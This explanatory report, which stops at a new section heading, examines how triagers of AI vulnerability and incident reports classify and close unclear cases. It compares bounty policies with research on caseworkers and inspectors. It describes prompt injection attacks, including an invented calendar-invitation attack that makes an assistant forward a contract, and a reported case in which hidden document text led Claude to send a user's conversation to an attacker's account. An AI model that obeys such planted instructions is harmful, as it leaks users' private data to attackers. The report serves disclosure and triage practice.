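# How staff who receive AI incident and vulnerability reports decide unclear cases, and why valid reports get closed

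## What happens to a report that an AI system has failed?

AI flaw reporting means telling the maker of an AI system, or an outside body, that the system has done harm or could do it. Security researchers, ordinary users and company employees send reports through web forms, mailboxes and feedback buttons. These channels and the steps that follow are called intake. A small number of staff, called triagers, read the reports and do triage, the first assessment of whether a report is real, in scope and urgent, and of who should handle it. They can pass a report to engineers or close it, and closing it ends the work even if nothing has been fixed.

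Most of the procedures for handling these reports come from computer security, where companies have long run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Google awarded over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. AI has been a small part of these programmes. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google security executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) write that the company had paid a total of just over $430,000 for AI-related issues.

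### Four words for what goes wrong

The broadest term is "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. For example, a chatbot that would give a child advice on extreme dieting, against its developer's rules, has a flaw even if no child has asked yet.

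An incident is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, such as a coding agent deleting a firm's customer records. The agent's tendency to delete files when a disk fills up was already a hazard, which is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard", but attribute the first term to security professionals and the second to safety engineers. In practice, a vulnerability usually involves an attacker. For example, an attacker could exploit one by hiding text in a web page that makes a browsing assistant send them its user's saved passwords.

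### Who reads the reports

At many companies, the first person to read a report works for an outside platform. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, for example, host bounty programmes and sell triage as a service. Anthropic runs its bounties on HackerOne, and SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's safety bounty runs on Bugcrowd. If a programme buys HackerOne's triage, HackerOne's analysts validate a report before the customer's team reviews it and settles the severity. At Intigriti, a third platform, triagers may close a report as a duplicate, spam or out of scope before the customer reviews it. Intigriti's *Submission lifecycle* states that the purpose is to reduce noise for the customer's team.

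An AI company usually has a security team, which looks after code, accounts and servers, and a safety team, which studies what the model says and does and works on its training and filters. At Microsoft, the security team is the Microsoft Security Response Center. The companies' published policies mostly cover what reporters may send, with little on how staff decide, so the best public view of the daily work comes from outside the AI labs. GitLab, a software company, publishes its runbook. GitLab's engineers take turns handling the queue, and its *HackerOne Process* instructs them to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation of reports. Automation handles reports of medium and low severity.

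Reports also go to organisations that have no product to repair. The editors of the AI Incident Database collect reports about any company's system, as do the AI Vulnerability Database and a monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, takes reports of security incidents. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports of vulnerabilities and coordinates between the companies affected.

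### One report, step by step

In an invented example, a researcher is testing an assistant that reads its user's email and calendar. She sends a test account an invitation with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest contract to an outside address. When the user asks about the day's events, the assistant reads the invitation and forwards the contract. This works in about six out of ten tries. Security staff call this a prompt injection, in which a system takes in text as data and then follows it as an instruction.

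The person reporting the failure fills in a form. HackerOne (2025) advises reporters to name the affected product, propose a severity and put a short summary at the top. These choices affect what happens next, because a triager with a long queue will probably treat the summary as the whole report.

The triager searches for duplicates, which immediately requires judgement. Suppose someone reported the same trick last month using an email instead of an invitation. Her report is new if the flaw is defined as "the assistant obeys calendar text", but a duplicate if it is defined as "the assistant obeys text it reads". The broader definition would also make nearly every future prompt injection report a duplicate. The published rules lean towards the broad reading. HackerOne allows the duplicate label wherever a single fix would resolve several submissions. Anthropic goes further for ways around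 the permission prompt in its coding tool, Claude Code. It is working on a general fix and is likely to close reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them, so triagers have to predict what an unfinished fix will cover.

The triager next checks the report against the channel's scope, the published list of what it accepts and refuses. The triager can accurately classify the researcher's case either as a data leak, which is a security matter, or as a model following a bad instruction, which sounds like model behaviour.

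Then the triager tries to reproduce the behaviour. Ordinary software mostly fails the same way each time, but a language model may not. OpenAI requires hijacks of this kind to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, and the researcher's case qualifies at 60%. The triager could still miss this by chance. If each try is independent, a triager who makes ten tries has about a one-in-six chance of seeing four or fewer successes, which would put the flaw below the threshold. One who stops after three has about a 6% chance of seeing none. The triager also has to judge how many tries to make and whether to write back to the reporter before giving up.

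Once staff reproduce a flaw, they rate its severity. GitLab's engineers calculate a score under CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Microsoft has published a separate classification for AI systems, in which a prompt injection that exfiltrates another user's data is Critical if it needs no action by the user and Important if it needs some, such as a click. In the invented case, the user clicked on nothing but asked about the day's meetings, so the rating depends on whether asking counts as an action. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $8,000 for a complete report of this type rated Critical and up to $4,000 for one rated Important.

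Someone must now take responsibility for fixing the problem. The calendar team could strip hidden text from invitations, the assistant's team could require confirmation before anything leaves the account, and the model's trainers could teach it to ignore such instructions. Each team can reasonably argue that another should fix it. The model may even belong to another company. Microsoft, for example, asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. The triager has to guess where the cause lies, often from little evidence, because most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but none for its version or the product it ran in.

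If a team accepts the report and ships a fix, the platform may ask the researcher to retest it, and the report is closed as resolved. HackerOne notes that in rare cases even a validated report may be closed as duplicate or informative.

### What the closure labels mean

A report closed without a fix gets a label, and often the label is most of what the reporter learns.

A report marked "out of scope" fell outside the published list, but the flaw it describes may still be real. Bugcrowd asks its customers to cite the specific line that excludes the report, which at least gives the reporter something to dispute.

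"Intended behaviour" means that the system did what its designers meant it to do. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then execute those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on, not a vulnerability. GitLab's engineers similarly check whether a report describes "a feature". Neither HackerOne nor Bugcrowd has a separate status for intended behaviour, so a report closed for this reason has to be given a different status.

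"Not reproducible" means the triager could not make the failure happen with the information supplied. If a model fails only some of the time, not being able to reproduce a failure is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. HackerOne has no such label and puts these reports under "not applicable", which lowers the reporter's reputation on the platform by five points.

"Duplicate" means that someone else already reported the flaw or that the company already knew about it. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* requires the customer to name the original report, and the duplicate then takes the original's status. This rule is sensible when the first decision was right, but a wrong decision can carry over to every later report of the same flaw.

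"Informative" is the hardest closing status to interpret. HackerOne's *Report States* defines an informative report as one that contains valid information but requires no action. Programmes use the status for out-of-scope reports, known issues and risks the company has decided to accept. If a triager asks for more information and the report stays in that state for more than 30 days, it also closes automatically as informative. A reporter therefore cannot tell from the status alone whether the company weighed the risk and accepted it or the report closed automatically.

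Bugcrowd's version, "informational", replaced the blunter "won't fix". When Bugcrowd made the change, it promised in *The informational revolution* to treat the label clearly as an accepted outcome. Its guide for customers lists the label under accepted reports, but its guide for researchers, *Understanding substates*, lists it under rejected reports, while also marking informational reports as valid.

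### Security reports and reports about behaviour

All four large companies examined here separate security flaws in their systems from complaints about what their models say. They draw the line in roughly the same place but differ in what they do with the complaints.

Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 covers only infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own safety rules), harmful content and hallucinations. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty to its older security bounty, for real risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Google started its dedicated AI programme in October 2025. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that the company paused its separate open-source bounty a year later because of a flood of AI submissions. Microsoft last revised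 its Copilot bounty on 20 October 2026.

| Company | What the bounty accepts | Where reports about model behaviour go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, with a working proof of concept | A safety mailbox; a separate bounty covers the filters that guard its models |
| OpenAI | Security vulnerabilities; under the safety bounty, hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information and evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks are out of scope of the safety bounty, apart from occasional private campaigns on harms such as biological risk |
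| Google | Attacks that alter a victim's account or data, leak private information or extract a model's parameters | The feedback function inside each product |
| Microsoft | Copilot vulnerabilities rated Moderate or higher | The same portal as security reports, under the heading "AI derived harm" |

Google has given two reasons for directing content problems to in-product feedback rather than its reward programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that in-product feedback captures the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* also quotes the company telling researchers that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems, because its purpose is to encourage security and abuse reports and reward them quickly. The first reason is a good one, but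 it doesn't help researchers who want an answer from a named person, which a feedback button is less likely to provide than a bounty queue.

The companies also differ in who redirects a report sent to the wrong place. OpenAI's two teams may reroute submissions between the safety and security programmes. Anthropic's bounty policy directs the reporter to write to a different mailbox, but the company's Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, gives another address for the same kinds of problem. Microsoft accepts content reports but gives them no severity rating. Staff mark them in or out of scope largely by judgement, after considering how deep the model's answer went, how available the information was elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system.

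All four companies would probably consider the invented calendar case. OpenAI names this kind of hijack, Microsoft rates it, and Google accepts leaks of private information. Google's position is less clear on prompt injections, because SecurityWeek lists them among the exclusions while Longpre and colleagues count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope. Most likely, Google judges the damage and ignores the technique. Anthropic's policy does not name prompt injection, so a triager there would have to decide whether a forwarded contract is a fault in the product or an issue of "model content and responses".

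A failure with no attacker is harder to classify. The coding agent that deletes files on its own fits OpenAI's clause on agents that take potentially harmful actions, provided the reporter can show plausible and material harm. Microsoft's security ratings for manipulated models are based on what an attacker gains, and its content categories mostly cover text and images. However, Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything missing from its list at its discretion.

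### Two ways to be wrong

A triager can spend hours investigating a report that turns out to describe no real flaw, which takes skilled work away from other reports in the queue. A triager can also close a report of a real flaw that the organisation would have wanted to examine. This is a wrongful closure, and it leaves the flaw in the product.

With the same staff and information, a rule that reduces one error, closing valid reports or pursuing invalid ones, tends to increase the other. If OpenAI lowered the success rate it requires of an attack from 50% to 20%, its triagers would catch more hijacks that work only occasionally, but they would also spend more days trying to reproduce attacks that never work. The current rule lets them reject a report of an attack that leaks a stranger's documents 30% of the time. Whether that closure is wrongful depends on whether OpenAI would have wanted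 to know about the attack.

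## How do caseworkers and inspectors classify unclear cases, and does the research carry over?

The published rules for AI reports leave triagers a lot to decide. A triager can tell whether an attack clears OpenAI's 50% threshold by counting successes, but has to use judgment to decide whether a forwarded contract is a security flaw or a case of bad model behaviour, and how many tries a doubtful report deserves. Nobody appears to have published a study that observes AI report triagers making these choices, but researchers have spent more than fifty years studying other people who decide individual cases under general rules, including police officers, benefits examiners, asylum caseworkers and food inspectors. Applying their findings to AI triage is an inference, and some findings carry over much better than others.

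### Lipsky's theory of street-level bureaucracy

Much of this research starts from the work of the political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) drew together existing studies of police officers, teachers and lower-court judges in American cities. He defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who constantly deals with citizens, works with considerable independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. Part of that independence is frontline discretion, which is staff's freedom in applying general rules to individual cases.

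The theory is about jobs with three difficulties. There are too few staff for the number of clients, and too little time and information for each decision. Staff face threats or regular challenges to their authority. People also expect contradictory things of them, such as treating everyone alike while judging each case on its own merits. For example, a police officer breaking up a bar fight may arrest both people because there is no time to find out who started it.

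Staff cope by developing what Lipsky calls simplifications and routines. Simplifications are mental categories that make a confusing environment easier to manage. Police officers, for instance, learn to use people's walk, clothing or race to judge who might attack them. Routines are habitual ways of getting through the work, such as setting bail without knowing the defendant's background.

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) argued that many small shortcuts like these can together turn a policy away from what its makers intended. In practice, front-line staff make the policy that people experience. For example, every defendant may have a legal right to a proper hearing, but many appear before a judge who is trying to clear the day's list.

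One common shortcut is rationing, or limiting what each person gets because there is not enough for everyone. Agencies can ration a service without announcing it by making it tiresome or expensive to use. Lipsky's 1969 examples include New York's procedures for reporting housing violations, which few people could figure out. Police departments that rarely solved burglaries investigated them only briefly, and residents then reported fewer of them. The police could easily mistake that drop in reports for a drop in burglaries.

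Staff also favour people who have the qualities their organisation values or who seem likely to succeed. A teacher who cannot reach a whole class may concentrate on the few pupils who seem bright. Some judges give a handful of cases a full hearing while many other people wait. As Lipsky points out, it is hard to blame a judge for hearing a case properly, but doing so leaves less time for the other cases.

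Finally, staff sort people into types, and acting on those types can produce evidence that seems to confirm them. If police patrol one group more heavily because they expect trouble from it, they will have more confrontations with that group. Lipsky thought that staff with no stereotypes at all would still need categories to get through the work, although in American cities the available stereotypes shaped the categories they used. This helps explain why clients often see bias in what staff consider a neutral response to a heavy workload.

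Lipsky observed that juvenile court judges relied so heavily on reports from police and probation officers that the officers were in effect making the decisions. This looks especially relevant to companies that hire outside triagers. An AI company that accepts a platform's first assessment without checking it would be in a similar position to those judges.

The 1969 paper bases its hypotheses on other people's fieldwork and contains no measurements of its own. Lipsky has also drawn criticism for concentrating on the front line. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* uses a qualitative study to argue that senior managers also have considerable discretion, and that their choices help create the confused policies and short resources that front-line staff have to cope with. This criticism probably applies to AI intake too, because triagers do not decide how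 many triagers a company employs and usually work to a scope that someone else approved.

### Judging a case against the rest of the queue

Lipsky explains why staff sort cases into types but says less about how they decide where an unclear case belongs. Emerson (1983) argued in *Holistic Effects in Social Control Decision-Making* that officials often judge a case by comparing it with the other cases they see, weighing it against other demands on their time, and considering what it will commit them to later. Emerson, a sociologist, based the argument on many earlier studies and some of his own fieldwork in a juvenile court.

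One of those studies, from 1934, covered 1,000 schoolchildren, 611 of whom had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174. A second group examined the 215 children the first group had passed and recommended it for 99. A third group examined the remaining 116 and recommended it for nearly half. The sociologist Eliot Freidson concluded that the doctors were using a sliding scale, with each group picking out the worst throats among the children it saw. The figures alone do not prove this, because doctors who recommended the operation at random for slightly under half the children would have produced the same pattern.

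A classroom experiment by the psychologist Allen Parducci gives cleaner evidence. Students rated the wrongness of various acts from 1 to 5. Half had a list of mostly mild acts and half had a nastier list, but six acts appeared on both. Parducci told the students to judge each act on its own. Those with the mild list still rated poisoning a neighbour's barking dog more harshly, at an average of 4.19 against 3.65, and pocketing a waitress's tip at 3.32 against 2.46. The students had nothing at stake and no training in judging such things.

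Police and prosecutors show a similar pattern at work. In one department, the detectives who handled major crimes rarely investigated batteries, which looked minor beside their other cases. The juvenile detectives, who mostly saw petty theft and mischief, treated a battery as fairly important. New prosecutors are often outraged by cases their experienced colleagues consider routine, and ask for longer sentences until they get used to the work.

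This effect has limits. Emerson expected officials to agree about extreme cases whatever else they handled, and to differ mostly on the cases in between. Familiarity also does not always make people more lenient. In a survey he cites, criminal justice staff rated most crimes as less serious than the public did, but they gave higher seriousness ratings than the public did to violent crimes against people the offender knew and to crimes against public order or trust.

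Unclear AI reports are almost by definition middling cases, so a sliding scale would probably matter most for them. A security team that spends its week on complete account takeovers might consider the invented calendar report minor, while a safety team that mostly reads complaints about rude answers might find it alarming. Escalation, which means passing a report to someone with more time, expertise or authority, does not necessarily solve this. Emerson describes young people whom agencies with milder cases considered serious delinquents but juvenile courts saw as "good kids". A senior security engineer who sees only the worst reports could likewise consider a report minor even though it worried the triager.

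Caseload has a separate effect on how staff classify cases. Parole officers in Chicago had large caseloads and gave most parolees little attention. One officer worried about only a dozen men and saw most of the others two or three times a year. The officers spent their time on a few dangerous men and on those they called "sincere", who were willing to accept counselling. They decided who was sincere within the first week or two. Emerson suggests that with more time they might have won over some men who were hostile at first, so the category partly reflected how much time the officers had. Marking a report "not reproducible" after three tries could also partly reflect how much time staff had.

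Hiring more staff would not necessarily change the decisions. Researchers found that heavy caseloads were not the main cause of plea bargaining. Lawyers and judges bargained because they thought the results were fair, and one prosecutor said bargaining would continue even with ten cases a day. More triagers should help if the team closes a certain kind of report for lack of time, but if everyone on the team considers it a non-issue, they would probably go on closing it even with an empty queue.

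Finally, Emerson points out that teachers who want to establish control may punish the first offence of the year more harshly than later ones, because they expect it to set a precedent. Similarly, a triager who accepts the first report of hidden text in a calendar may also be deciding how the company will treat hidden text in emails, documents and web pages. That is a reason to take the first report more seriously, but the triager could also feel that accepting it is too large a commitment to make alone.

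### Judging the person and judging the file

Much of the research on front-line work is about how staff judge the people they deal with. Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories from police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors. They concluded that these workers often first decide what sort of person they are dealing with and how much help that person deserves, then use the rules to give or withhold it.

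Triagers mostly judge documents, so a better comparison is with the US Social Security disability programme, which pays benefits to people who cannot work. State agencies make the first decision on each claim. According to a document published by the House Ways and Means Committee (2017), their examiners do not meet claimants and must rely on medical evidence. The agencies received over 3.3 million initial claims in the 2011 fiscal year, a record at the time.

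Keiser (2010), in *Understanding Street-Level Bureaucrats' Decision Making*, tested what influences these examiners. Their decisions varied with which of the agency's goals they adhered to, how they saw other people in the system, and how quickly they worked. Keiser found no evidence that their opinions of claimants explained the decisions when they had no face-to-face contact. This suggests that judgements of personal worth matter less when staff decide from paperwork, and that a triage team's priorities and pace may matter more than its opinion of reporters. However, failing to find an effect in one programme does not prove there is none. Reporting platforms can also differ from paperwork by showing triagers a well-known name or a high reputation score, which they could use in addition to the evidence.

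Examiners are inconsistent even when they decide from a file. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2011), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, used data on everyone who applied to the programme and matched applications to the examiners who decided them. They used differences in how often examiners allow claims to measure how benefits affect employment. This method depends on some applicants getting benefits from one examiner that another would have refused.

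Asylum caseworkers judge a person as well as a file. They interview applicants and then decide, often with little other evidence, whether to believe them. Affolter's *Regular matters* notes that the Swiss migration office rejects most asylum claims, usually because caseworkers do not find the story credible. Its explanation focuses on routines that caseworkers largely do not question, including how they think and feel as well as what they do. Miaz, who also did fieldwork in the office, found in *From the Law to the Decision* that checks by superiors and colleagues encouraged a strict reading of the law, as did the working rules that staff had written for applying it.

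Caseworkers in the Swiss office tend to treat a decision as correct if their superior approves it and, on appeal, the court upholds it. This allows quite different practices. At one point, staff at one reception centre were testing and rejecting applicants from a certain country while staff at another were quickly accepting them. The office had written guidance for the most common countries of origin, but the guidance sometimes lagged behind what staff were doing.

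How much work an argument took also affected whether caseworkers used it. One superior told a caseworker to stop looking for outside facts that contradicted applicants' stories, because this took too long, and to argue instead that the stories lacked substance, which required only the interview transcript. Both arguments were legally acceptable. Staff who handle AI reports would face a similar choice between trying to reproduce a failure and closing the report because it lacks detail. Either can be reasonable, but only trying to reproduce the failure can show that a badly written report is true.

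Most of these caseworkers saw no conflict between being fair to the applicant and protecting the system, because they believed that refusing weak claims preserved asylum for people who needed it. A triager could easily think the same way about closing weak reports to leave time for strong ones. This is sensible if the triager can tell which reports are weak. Ethnographic work like this is good at showing how staff reason, but it cannot establish how many rejected applicants were telling the truth.

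### How the working day affects an inspection

Food safety inspectors' decisions are easier to measure, because each inspector repeatedly visits the same kinds of establishment. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed thousands of inspections by local health departments. It compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment on different occasions, so differences in inspectors' strictness or kitchens' usual cleanliness could not by themselves explain the results.

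Each additional inspection in an inspector's day led to 3.15% fewer recorded violations. On that estimate, a kitchen inspected fourth would get about 9% fewer than if the inspector had gone there first. Inspectors also recorded 5.07% fewer violations when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Each extra violation an inspector recorded at one establishment increased the number they recorded at the next by 1.51%.

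Inspectors do not seem to leave the cleanest kitchens until last. Ibanez and Toffel checked each establishment's previous results and found almost no relation between a bad record and the time of day it was inspected, with worse establishments coming slightly later. They could not observe the true number of violations, so they assumed that inspectors miss violations but do not invent them, and counted lower numbers as missed violations.

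These effects are small for a single visit. An establishment typically had two or three violations at its previous inspection, so 3.15% is less than a tenth of a violation. But the effects add up over many visits. Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* lists 5,328 inspections that came first in an inspector's day and 3,618 that came second. The final version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effect of the previous visit were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported that this could spare Americans 19 million foodborne illnesses. That figure needs much more caution because inspection records count violations, not illnesses.

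Fatigue would probably push a triager towards closing reports, because closing usually takes the least effort. Food inspectors and judges both seem to have drifted towards the decision that took less effort. For an inspector, the easier decision is to record less. Ibanez and Toffel also cite work by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso on eight judges, who became more likely to refuse parole as they made more decisions in a day. Refusing parole left things as they were, and the effect weakened after a food break.

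The effect of the previous case is harder to predict. Food inspectors became stricter after inspecting a bad kitchen. But Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that judges, loan reviewers and baseball umpires were more likely to accept immediately after rejecting, and vice versa. A triager who has just confirmed a serious flaw might therefore examine the next report more closely or dismiss it more quickly.

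### The case for discretion

A large experiment with pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat is good evidence that discretion can be useful, even though the findings above make it look like a source of error that stricter rules would remove.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator, which had too few inspectors for the number of polluting plants and normally chose which plants to visit. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the design in a project summary of the same name. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to receive extra inspections and used the other 479 for comparison. Each plant assigned extra inspections was to get at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about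 three a year. The regulator could not choose where the extra visits went.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, reported that plants in the first group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. However, the extra visits did not make the regulator more likely to identify extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit, and they did not significantly reduce average emissions.

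The explanation in the 2018 version is that the regulator had been choosing well which plants to inspect. When it made its own choices, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices, using the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

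Giving every AI report the same number of tries would have some of the weakness of those random inspections, because triagers would spend as much effort on a report with an obvious mistake as on one that an experienced triager found worrying. The Gujarat result therefore supports letting triagers decide which unclear reports deserve a long investigation.

The Gujarat study gives weaker support for letting triagers decide which reports to close. The regulator was choosing where to look, and each visit gave inspectors a chance to measure a plant's emissions. A triager who closes a report without testing it learns nothing about whether the choice was right. Even with inspections, the Gujarat regulator had poor information on pollution, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator with poor information can wrongly think a plant is clean, visit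 it less than once a year and take a long time to discover the mistake.

### How well the comparison holds

AI triagers fall outside Lipsky's definition of street-level bureaucrats because most work for private companies and they rarely meet the people whose reports they read. The comparison is useful only if the conditions that produced the findings about street-level bureaucrats also exist in AI intake. Four of those conditions seem to exist there, at least partly.

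| Condition | In public services | In AI intake |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | Big-city judges in Lipsky's account process tens of thousands of cases a year | Google paused its open-source bounty because of a flood of AI submissions |
| Vague rules | Swiss asylum staff wrote their own working rules for applying the law, as Miaz found | Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything missing from its list at its discretion |
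| Thin information | US disability examiners decide from medical files without meeting claimants | Most reporting forms have no field for the model's version or the product it ran in |
| Weak supervision | Police officers and teachers do much of their work independently | Intigriti's triagers may close some reports before the customer reviews them |

The evidence in the right-hand column comes from policies, forms and news reports, so it describes triagers' working conditions but not how triagers respond to them. The Google example also concerns ordinary software more than AI flaws. Supervision is the least certain of the four similarities because companies generally do not publish how often a second person checks a closed report. The Swiss office shows that close supervision can make staff stricter, so whether more checking would reduce wrongful closures depends on what the checkers look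 for.

The public-service research also has limits. *Street-Level bureaucracy in public administration* (Chang and Brewer, 2022) reviewed 214 English-language articles published between 1980 and 2019, which used American cases or samples 102 times and European ones 81 times. Interviews were the most common source of data, used in 83 articles, while only 12 articles used experiments. Most of this literature is therefore better evidence of how staff in Western public services explain their work than of how often they get decisions wrong. Because the review covered only public administration, it would probably have missed a study of triagers at private companies.

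The differences between the jobs affect some findings more than others. A triager can often test a claim by running the same prompt on the same product, while an asylum caseworker cannot reproduce the persecution an applicant describes. AI triage should therefore depend less on whether a story sounds credible, and Keiser's results also suggest this. But testing takes time, and a triager has to decide how much time to spend before knowing whether the report is valid. First impressions can still decide the outcome if the triager tests an unconvincing report three times and a convincing one thirty times. The findings on sliding scales and fatigue should carry over reasonably well, since neither requires the person deciding to meet anyone.

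Reporters also differ from most of the clients Lipsky described, who had not chosen to deal with the police or the courts and had little influence over how staff saw their jobs. A security researcher chooses to send a report and can publish the flaw if the company closes it. That gives the company a reason to handle reports carefully, particularly those from researchers with a large audience. An ordinary user who presses a feedback button has much less influence. Both can also stop reporting, as the burglary victims did, and the company may never learn what they would have reported.

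Paying for reports makes triage more like the disability and asylum systems, because staff in all three know that the person making the claim gains if the claim is accepted. Applicants for asylum or benefits have far more at stake, but in each setting this knowledge can make doubt seem like the professional response. A bounty of several thousand dollars also encourages people to send weak reports, and triagers who see many of these may become suspicious of reporters in general.

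The largest difference may be that the triager's employer usually owns the product. A triager who accepts a report may be telling colleagues that something they built is unsafe, whereas a benefits examiner who allows a claim is not admitting that the agency made a mistake. Environmental auditors in Gujarat are a closer comparison. In *Truthtelling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. A bounty platform also depends on the company whose product it assesses. However, the plants needed an audit that showed they were within the limit, while a company that runs a bounty offers money to hear about its flaws. How far the finding applies to triage depends on whether the people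 who pay for triage want to hear about a particular flaw, and they often have not said whether they do when the flaw is AI behaviour outside the published scope.

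## Which AI reports have been turned away, and on what grounds?

Most AI companies have not said publicly whether they want reports of AI flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bug bounty platforms, the vendors' websites and the standard file where a website can list its security contact. Of these vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind.

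Piao and colleagues sort all 264 vendors into three profiles. They call 46 (17%) proactive because they explain which AI flaws they accept or where to send them. Another 115 (44%) are silent because they take security reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are "restrictive", but only seven of these explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all.

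A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has such a policy but has fixed at least one serious prompt injection flaw. A reporter could not have predicted this from the policy.

In the policies that mention AI, Piao and colleagues counted 140 places where a vendor lists a type of flaw as in or out of scope. About two-thirds of these list the flaw as in scope. The percentages in the table are shares of the mentions of each type, not shares of vendors.

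| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share of mentions in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These numbers are small. Even if each of the ten acceptances of prompt injection came from a different company, they would cover less than 4% of the 264 vendors. The wording of a report also seems to matter. A prompt injection that leaks a customer's files fits both the first and third rows of the table, so a reporter would probably do better to describe it by its result than by its technique.

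Vendors gave several reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven considered the behaviour expected, five cited failures that nobody can reliably reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the session of the user who tries them. OpenAI argued that fixing what a model says usually takes substantial research, so bounties for individual faults are a poor fit.

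Those are sensible reasons not to pay for each report, but weaker reasons not to record it. Piao and colleagues linked 320 public incidents to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of those incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The 41% may be too high, because the AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice misinformation than a quietly repaired security flaw.

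Scope also changes quickly. Vendors made 205 AI-related changes to their policies between 2018 and August 2025, so a triager could correctly close a report that would have been in scope a few months later. The survey covers only what companies publish, and staff may decide a case differently than the policy suggests.

### A report closed within an hour

The best documented example began on 25 October 2025, when the independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic a way to extract users' data from Claude, its AI assistant. Claude can run code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and Anthropic had recently allowed that code to make network requests. By default, the code could reach only a short list of approved sites, mostly suppliers of software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own API, the service through which other programs use Claude.

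In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's earlier conversation to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the transfer because the data went to an approved address.

Rehberger reported this through HackerOne. An hour later someone closed the report as "explicitly out of scope", calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger's post does not identify this person, who could have been a HackerOne analyst or a member of Anthropic's staff.

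There is a case for that label. The attack works only if the model obeys text it should treat as data, and making models resist such text is normally a job for the people who train them. The attack succeeded on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused for some time before Rehberger found a version that worked. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that outsiders could trick Claude into sending them information, and it advised users to watch Claude at work and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

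Rehberger thought the default network settings were also at fault, and he distinguished safety from security: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Embrace The Red's post proposed a remedy that required no change to the model: the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This is a good argument for calling the problem a security flaw, because an engineer could fix it even if the model still obeyed text it should have ignored.

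Anthropic changed its position after Rehberger published. By his account, the company confirmed on 30 October that data theft of this kind was in scope and agreed that closing the report had been a mistake, which it blamed on a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* also reported the reversal.

This was therefore clearly a wrongful closure by the company's own standard, but its cause is less clear. The triager may have misread the policy, or the policy may have made the mistake easy. An hour is long enough to compare a report's summary with a list of exclusions, but probably too short to seriously try to reproduce an attack that Rehberger had trouble repeating.

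### The same route in a new product

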